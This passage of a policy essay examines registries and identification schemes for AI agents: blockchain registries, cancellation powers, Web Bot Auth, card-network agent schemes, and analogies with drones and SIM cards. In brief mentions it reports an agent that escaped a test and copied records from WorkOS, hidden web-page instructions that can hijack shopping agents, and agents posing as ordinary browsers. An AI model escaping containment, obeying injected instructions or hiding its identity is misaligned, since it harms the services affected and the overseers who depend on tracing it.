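The strongest check on a bad registry may be a large company that stops accepting its identifiers. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority, because it had repeatedly failed to follow the industry's rules. No court or regulator ordered this. Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor, the following year. Google gave its reasons and several months' notice, and websites could switch to other authorities, but Entrust had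 no independent body to appeal to.

For agents, the equivalent of a browser maker might be a card network or a large marketplace. It could refuse identifiers from a registry that didn't check the agents' owners, which would protect hotels that have no time to study registries themselves. It could also refuse a registry that served its competitors' agents. Competition law forbids some of this conduct, but such cases often take years.

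A consortium may also change hands or lose its original purpose. In 2019, the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry for .org domains to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for $1.135 billion. Charities feared higher prices and censorship. ICANN refused consent in April 2020, shortly after California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits there, urged it to do so. An agent registry's founding rules could require outside approval for a sale, since the buyer would also get all its records on agents' owners.

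### A public blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update under shared rules, so no single company can edit it. ERC-8004, first published in August 2025, is a proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. It describes three registries, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

Suppose the travel firm wants to register its booking agent there.

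1. The firm sends a signed request to the identity registry and pays a transaction fee. The registry issues a token with a number, say 5120, and records the web address of a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. Whoever holds the key to the firm's account controls the token.
2. After a stay, the hotel can post a score for agent 5120 in the reputation registry, and the firm can post a reply.
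3. The firm can ask an outside checker to confirm that the agent did a task correctly. The checker posts a result from 0 to 100 in the validation registry.

Anybody can read all of this without permission, and the records would survive the failure of the company that wrote the software. But no step requires the firm to give its legal name, so the hotel wouldn't know whom to sue. ERC-8004 forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but a scammer can open 1,000 new accounts in a few minutes and write 1,000 good reviews, so the hotel would have to decide which reviewers to believe.

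Owner records are hard to hide on a public blockchain. If a registry published a hash of each owner's Estonian personal code, anyone could recover the codes by hashing every possible one and looking for matches. Each code consists of a digit for sex and century of birth, a date of birth, a three-digit serial number and a check digit calculated from the rest. For people born over the past 100 years, that leaves about 2 × 36,500 × 1,000 = 73 million possibilities. A laptop that tried a million a second would finish in 73 seconds.

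The registry could prevent this by adding a long random number to each code before hashing it. But then somebody would have to keep the random numbers and the names in a private file, and a court would have to go to whoever kept it. The scheme would then depend on an ordinary registry, and the blockchain would only be its public log.

Encrypting the name and publishing the result is riskier. Thousands of computers would copy the encrypted name, and nobody could recall the copies if a thief later obtained the key. Deleting an owner's data after six years, or at all, would also be difficult. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advised that organisations should generally not store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles.

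Payments can expose an owner even if the registry entry doesn't. If the firm pays the fee from an account it also uses to pay suppliers, every supplier can connect the firm with agent 5120 and any other agents the account controls.

Because the registry has no operator, a government can't order a clerk to strike off a dissident's agent, but nobody can strike off a scammer's agent either. If a thief steals the firm's key and transfers the token to another account, the registry has no staff to reverse the transfer. Ethereum's users are unlikely to intervene over a loss as small as thirty hotel rooms, though they have reversed a much larger theft. In 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency from an investment fund, most users adopted new software that returned the money. Some refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency.

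Some registry programs give an administrator a key that can change the program's code. This makes errors easier to fix, but it also makes whoever holds the key an operator. Users need to know who the holder is and which court can give the holder orders.

### The power to cancel

Cancelling an identifier can do more damage than a fine. Steve Marshall, an English travel agent who lived in Spain, sold holidays in Cuba and elsewhere, mostly to Europeans. In October 2007, his American domain registrar, eNom, disabled about 80 of his websites because they were on a US Treasury blacklist connected with the embargo on Cuba. Marshall hadn't had a court hearing. He had to rebuild his business under new addresses with a European registrar.

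If most hotels and banks accepted only registered agents, the owner of a cancelled agent could be worse off than Marshall, who could at least move to another registrar. Suppose the travel firm's agent earns €600 a day in commission. A 30-day suspension while the firm appealed would cost it €18,000, whereas the thirty unpaid rooms, at €150 each, cost the hotel €4,500. But if the registry waited for the appeal before acting, a thief could keep making false bookings every ten seconds.

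If registries suspended agents automatically, many of the suspensions would be mistaken. Suppose a registry has a million agents, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its software detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The registry would suspend 950 harmful agents and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 84% of the suspended agents would have done nothing wrong. The software might still be useful for choosing cases for a person to review, or for imposing a spending limit for an hour.

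Sometimes a registry has to cancel identifiers even though nobody has misbehaved. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 ID cards because researchers had found a flaw in the chips. Cardholders could renew their certificates, and people with the phone-based Mobile-ID could carry on as before. If Estonia gives each person only one agent code, and suspending it stops all of that person's agents, a fault in the agent that pays bills could also stop the one that manages medical appointments. Giving each agent its own code or key would avoid this.

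Several rules would make the power safer:

- A registry could suspend an agent at once if its key had been stolen or it was causing serious harm, but the suspension would end after, say, three days unless a person reviewed it.
- The owner would get the reasons and the evidence, with the complainant's name removed where necessary.
- For anything longer, someone outside the registry would decide, and the owner could appeal to a court.
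- Cancellation would normally cover one agent. Banning a person from registering any agent would need a court order.

The EU already limits exclusion from banking, another essential service. Since 2016, consumers living legally in the EU have had a right to a basic bank account, which a bank may refuse only on limited grounds, such as money-laundering rules. A right to a basic agent identifier could work similarly. The identifier might let an agent send messages and make prepaid purchases, but not buy on credit.

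Registries will also face demands to cancel whole groups of agents for political reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral and had no power to impose sanctions. Cutting off .ru would also have affected Russians who opposed the war. An agent registry based in one country would find it harder to stay neutral, because it would have to obey that country's sanctions, as eNom did.

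### Public duties and the laxest registry

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes making registration part of a country's legal system. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a register would list each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against them and the relevant law as it happened.

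They argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whether that permission was valid or who is legally responsible for the agent, which courts can decide only slowly and after the fact. They also worry about strict liability, under which owners would pay even if they had been careful. They expect that, without better records, owners would have no practical way to manage that risk or insure against it.

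AULA would use an independent registry in which government has a role, and it treats revocation as a "legal kill switch" that ends an agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues think organisations should admit only registered agents, and they consider making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Such a requirement would make the registry far more useful to victims, but it would also make a wrongful cancellation far more harmful. They list the registry's governance among their open questions, but the registry would hold so much power that the answer could decide whether the scheme is acceptable.

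A registry with public duties would have to obey court orders, give reasons for its decisions and let a regulator inspect its files. It could also publish how many names it disclosed, how many agents it cancelled each year and how often appeals succeeded. These duties make abuse easier to find if the court and the regulator are independent.

Competition protects owners differently, because an owner whom one registry refuses or overcharges can go to another, as Marshall did. No single registry has everyone's records, and no single official can shut every agent out. But dishonest owners can also choose their registry. Suppose 1,000 scammers apply to registries that each catch 90% of false identities, so 100 get through. Then a cheaper registry opens that catches only 10%. If all 1,000 go there instead, 900 get through, and the stricter checks at other registries no longer protect a hotel that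 accepts every registry.

Something similar happened with domain names. Freenom, a Dutch company, gave away domains under .tk and several other country endings, and phishers often used these domains. ICANN's contracts don't cover country endings, so it had little control over how Freenom ran them. In March 2023, Meta sued Freenom, alleging that it ignored complaints about abuse. Freenom stopped accepting new registrations, and in February 2024 it announced that it was leaving the domain business.

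Shipping has long dealt with lax registers. A shipowner can choose which country's flag to fly, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's merchant shipping capacity. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's register. Ports can't stop owners from choosing a lenient flag, but they can inspect the ships. Maritime authorities in Europe and Canada publish a ranking of flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships with low-ranked flags face more inspections, and those detained repeatedly can lose access to ports. The ranking gives honest owners a reason to avoid the worst registers.

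Hotels could treat agent registries the same way if somebody published how many of each registry's owner records turned out to be false and how long it took to answer lawful requests. A hotel might give credit to agents from a reliable registry and ask the others to pay in advance. A small hotel wouldn't do this research, but its booking software provider or card company could.

Several registries under a common legal minimum seem better than either a single register or an open market. The minimum should cover identity checks, retention of owner records, liability for careless registration, and appeals to an outside body against cancellation. Registries could then compete on price and service. A small country may not have enough agents to support several registries. A state register like Estonia's could be sensible there, provided it also accepts identifiers from abroad and doesn't become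 the only way to do business.

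## Agents that do not register

A registry can only identify owners who are on file, and people who plan to do harm have good reason to stay off it. They can also avoid the companies that might make them register by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. No AI company sees what an agent run this way does, and the model's developer can't switch off the copies people already have.

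People who mean harm are unlikely to register their agents, which is a serious limitation of a registry, but harmful agents can also belong to people who mean no harm. The agent that copied records from WorkOS belonged to a security researcher and had escaped from a test. A travel firm that leaves thirty rooms unpaid may have intended to pay when it registered. A registry could help victims trace owners like these. It could also help against unregistered agents, because once most honest owners have registered, a missing identifier is a reason for caution.

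### A million agents

Suppose there are a million agents, of which 1% are harmful. Owners register 90% of the harmless agents and 20% of the harmful ones.

| | Registered | Unregistered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 891,000 | 99,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful share | 0.22% | 7.5% | 1% |

Victims can trace only 2,000 of the 10,000 harmful agents. But an unregistered agent is about 33 times as likely to be harmful as a registered one. Before the hotel checks an agent's registration, the odds that the agent is harmful are 1 to 99. Harmful agents are eight times as likely as harmless ones to be unregistered (80% against 10%), so a missing registration raises the odds to 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%.

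The hotel still shouldn't turn away every unregistered agent, because it would refuse about twelve harmless customers for each harmful one. If a harmful agent always leaves a €150 room unpaid, the hotel loses an average of about €11 per booking from unregistered agents and 34 cents per booking from registered ones. It could ask unregistered agents to pay in advance and let registered agents pay later.

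The 1% is invented, and the real share may be much higher. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) put the rates of benign and malicious automation in the traffic the company monitors only half a percent apart. HUMAN sells protection against bots, and it counted interactions with all kinds of automated software, not agents. But if half of all agents were harmful and the registration rates stayed the same, 18% of registered agents would be harmful, and the hotel would want advance payment from registered agents too.

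### When harmful agents register as well

The warning works only if harmful agents register less often than harmless ones. Here are some other possibilities for the same million agents:

| Harmless agents that register | Harmful agents that register | Harmful share of registered | Harmful share of unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.22% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.89% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
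| 90% | 95% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 1.1% |

Scammers may register more often than honest owners if registration is cheap and they gain more from it. If 95% of scammers register, a registered agent is about twice as likely to be harmful as an unregistered one. Websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal showed a similar pattern. This would matter less if the scammers gave their real names, because victims could then trace almost all of them. But a scammer who can register cheaply can probably also do it under a false name or through a front man, and then registration neither indicates that an agent is safe nor helps victims trace its owner.

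Suppose a new registry covers 10% of harmless agents and 2% of harmful ones. An unregistered agent is then only slightly more likely to be harmful than the average agent, and a hotel that refused all unregistered agents would lose 90% of its harmless customers. Strict treatment makes sense only after most honest owners have registered their agents, but owners have little reason to do so until services treat registered agents better.

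Chan and colleagues suggest starting by giving agents their own channel into a service and making it more convenient than the human one. For example, the service could allow more requests per minute through that channel but require an identifier to use it. They warn that this may work only for a while, because agents will need a special channel less as they get better at using ordinary websites.

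### Where someone could check

Nobody can inspect every home computer, but most harmful agents have to use somebody else's service at some point.

| Place | What it could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | A registered identifier to post, order or open an account | Agents that look like people |
| Payment networks | A registered agent for each automated payment | Harm that involves no payment |
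| Cloud hosts | A responsible party for each agent on a rented server | Agents on home computers |
| App stores | A verified developer for each agent app | Software that people download elsewhere |

Cloud hosts could ask the person who accepts their terms to register as the party responsible for an agent. Computerworld (2026) reported that agents can now open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription and register a domain name for a user, but only after a human accepts Cloudflare's terms. A host would find it harder to discover that a customer who rented a server for something else was running an agent on it.

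App stores are a useful precedent. In August 2025, Google announced that most Android phones would install only apps from developers who had verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. It said it had found over 50 times more malware in apps from elsewhere on the internet than in its own store. That gap is even bigger than the hypothetical one between registered and unregistered agents, but identity checks can't explain all of it, because Google also scans the apps in its store. After developers objected, Google promised that experienced users would still be able to install unverified apps.

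An app store would verify the company that made an agent, not the person who runs it. It also wouldn't cover OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, if people downloaded it directly to their computers.

### Signed requests under Web Bot Auth

Websites need a way to recognise agents before they can treat them differently. Cloudflare proposed one, called Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes how it works. Suppose an AI company runs the travel firm's agent on its own servers:

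1. The company publishes a public key at a fixed address on its domain.
2. Whenever the agent contacts a website, the company's software signs the request. The signature covers at least the website's domain and the times when the signature was created and expires.
3. The request carries the signature, a list of what it covers and a pointer to the public key.
4. The hotel fetches the key and checks the signature. A security company such as Cloudflare or Akamai can do this on its behalf.
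5. The hotel admits the agent, limits what it can do or turns it away.

The signature doesn't have to cover the contents of the request, so it may prove that the agent contacted the hotel but not that it ordered two rooms. A claim for payment would then need a further signature on the booking. Keys also can't be revoked, so a company whose key has been stolen can only remove the key from its domain and wait for websites to fetch the new list.

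The signature also identifies the company that runs the agent, not its customer. For example, every request that Google signs for its agent comes from "agent.bot.goog", no matter which customer sent the agent. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a Hashed User ID, which lets a website block one abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. An AI company would have to send each website a different value for the same user to keep websites from combining their logs.

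The IETF adopted Web Bot Auth as a working group draft on 1 September 2026, but few agents use it fully. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven of the 30 published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

Other companies have since started signing their agents' requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests and calls this experimental. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent-hosting service. Meta began signing some requests from its personal assistant, Muse, around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change but still saw only "a relatively small number" of signed requests (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

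Identification rates also appear low more widely. In February, DataDome (2026) reported that 80% of AI agents didn't identify themselves properly. It also contacted about 700,000 websites under a false ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7% let the request through. DataDome sells a remedy for this, so it has an interest in alarming figures. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, Cloudflare's directory contains "hundreds of bots" that have declared what they do, and operators now submit about seven times as many new bots a year as in 2023. None of these figures measures the share of all agent traffic that carries a valid signature, but for now a missing signature is very weak evidence that an agent is harmful.

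Signing can expose impostors even before most companies adopt it. In February 2026, DataDome counted 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from one of Meta's crawlers. If Meta signed every request from that crawler, websites could reject any unsigned request that used its name.

### The card networks' schemes

Payment networks have more power than most websites because a shop that wants to accept cards has to follow their rules. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on its Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on its Agent Pay, which both use the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth.

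In both schemes, the agent's developer registers with the card network, which vets the agent and records its public key. When the agent visits a shop, it signs a message indicating whether it is browsing or ready to pay. The shop checks the signature against the network's list. Mastercard also replaces the card number with a token for that agent, so the agent never has to handle the number.

These schemes are promising for recourse because the bank already knows who the cardholder is, but a scammer can avoid them by asking for payment in cryptocurrency.

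Public adoption figures are scarce. In December 2025, Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, on a network that handles more than 200 billion payments a year. According to Rijo, the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands went through Agent Pay.

### An agent in an ordinary browser

A website learns about a visitor mainly from the network address, a line of text naming the browser, cookies (small files that keep a user logged in) and what the visitor does on the page. An agent that works inside its owner's browser has the owner's address and cookies and uses the same buttons and forms.

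The browser's name doesn't help much either. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that browsers have long imitated one another because many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. The line of text Chrome sends to identify itself includes the names Mozilla and Safari. Some smaller browsers claim to be Chrome, and so does Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that has a built-in agent.

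When a Comet user asks the agent to buy something, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to click. The shop receives requests only from the user's own computer. Columbia Journalism Review found that Comet and OpenAI's Atlas could both read a subscribers-only article, partly because publishers can't easily block them without also blocking human readers.

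A website cannot reliably identify agents by looking for behaviour that seems automated, such as clicking faster than a person could. An agent can slow down, and people who use accessibility software may navigate in unusual ways. Puzzles meant to tell people from machines are also unreliable, as Chan and colleagues point out. Websites therefore still need the limits on risky actions that Loosemore recommends.

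An agent that hides in its owner's logged-in account is less of a problem for recourse than one that uses a new account under a false name, because the shop already has the owner's payment details and delivery address.

American law currently gives websites limited help against such agents. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and sued Perplexity because its Comet agent didn't. In March 2026, Amazon won an order that kept the agent out of Amazon accounts, but a federal appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. The judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the agent is only a tool (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon therefore couldn't rely on federal or Californian computer crime law against Perplexity, though it can still set terms of service for its own customers. The appeals court left the ruling in place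 in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*), and the case continues in the lower court.

### Gatekeepers and rival agents

A company that can reliably identify agents can also use that ability to exclude them. EFF (2026) objects that Web Bot Auth would let websites block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid, including researchers, archivists and startups. For example, a shop with high prices might block a price comparison agent even if the agent is honest.

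Small developers may have trouble getting onto the lists. Agent Community, which has launched its own verification service, complains that developers must apply to Cloudflare, meet its policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic to be verified. Cloudflare also removes inactive agents. A hobbyist whose agent makes ten requests a day might not qualify, even if the agent is easy to trace.

Large platforms have commercial reasons to exclude other companies' agents. AEI, an American think tank, notes that Amazon has repeatedly changed its instructions to automated visitors to keep AI agents out, while eBay has banned "buy-for-me agents". Amazon has also been testing its own agent that buys from other companies' websites, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). A platform could describe a ban on rivals as a safety measure, and some of its concerns might be genuine, since hidden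 instructions on a web page can hijack a shopping agent.

Blocking identified agents also discourages honest developers from identifying theirs. The Decoder reports that Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through but now decides by category. Cloudflare says that since 15 September 2026, its default for new domains has been to block agents on pages with advertisements. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be turned away from a page that an agent posing as Chrome can read. If enough honest developers respond by hiding their agents, the lack of an identifier will no longer be a useful warning.

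A law could separate the two decisions by requiring large platforms to accept any registration that meets a common standard and to give a specific reason for refusing a registered agent. It could also bar them from favouring their own agents. Registration should be free or nearly free for individuals, but the identity check must still be thorough, so someone else would have to pay for it.

### Remote ID for drones

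The United States already requires some machines to identify themselves in public. Since September 2023, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required most drones over 250 grams to broadcast a Remote ID signal, which people nearby can receive on a phone. The signal contains a serial number or temporary session number, the drone's position and speed, and the position of the pilot or take-off point. The owner's name is in the FAA's registration records, which police can request.

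The design resembles a public registration proof with a private owner record, but it reveals more because a stranger with the right app can find the pilot. The FAA originally wanted drones to send their data over the internet to private companies as well, which could have produced a national record of flights. It dropped that part after objections about cost, unreliable connections and privacy.

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who sold racing drones, argued in court that Remote ID amounted to constant tracking without a warrant. In July 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. The judges reasoned that people who fly drones in the open air generally can't expect their location during the flight to be private. Pilots could still challenge particular uses of the data later.

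Putting the rule into practice has been slow. The FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024, partly because owners of older drones had trouble buying the add-on transmitters they needed. In June 2024, the US Government Accountability Office reported that many police forces knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA was still working on a way for them to quickly match a signal to a drone's owner. A criminal can also build a drone that broadcasts nothing. Police can still see such a drone overhead, but a website's operator may not realise that a visitor is an agent if it doesn't identify itself.

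### SIM card registration

Phone networks have tried registration on a much larger scale. By 2021, more than 150 countries required people to identify themselves when they bought a prepaid SIM card, according to GSMA, the mobile industry's association. Governments usually justified the rule as a way to fight crime, but in 2016 GSMA said there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduced crime. GSMA isn't neutral, because its members have to pay for the checks, but governments have offered little evidence to the contrary.

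Mexico started a national register of phone users in 2009 to combat kidnapping and extortion. The following year, recorded extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. Violent crime was already increasing, so the register may not have caused these increases. Lawmakers nevertheless concluded that it hadn't helped and repealed it within about three years. Criminals could use stolen phones or register in someone else's name. Mexico began registering phone lines again in January 2026.

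Governments can get phone companies to enforce such a rule. In 2015, Nigeria fined the operator MTN $5.2 billion, later reduced, for failing to disconnect about five million improperly registered SIM cards. Making the registrations accurate is harder. The Philippines introduced compulsory registration in December 2022, mainly to stop scam messages. The next year, investigators told senators they had registered SIM cards using identity documents with a picture of a monkey.

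In countries that require SIM registration, an unregistered card doesn't work, so a scammer has to register one, steal one or buy one that somebody else has registered. If checks are poor, harmful users end up on the register alongside everyone else, and registration no longer helps to tell them apart. A law that shut unregistered agents out of the whole internet would put the same pressure on their owners to get a registration by any means. If unregistered agents could still read public pages and use services that accept them, fewer scammers would need to fake a registration, and a hotel could still require unregistered agents to pay in advance.
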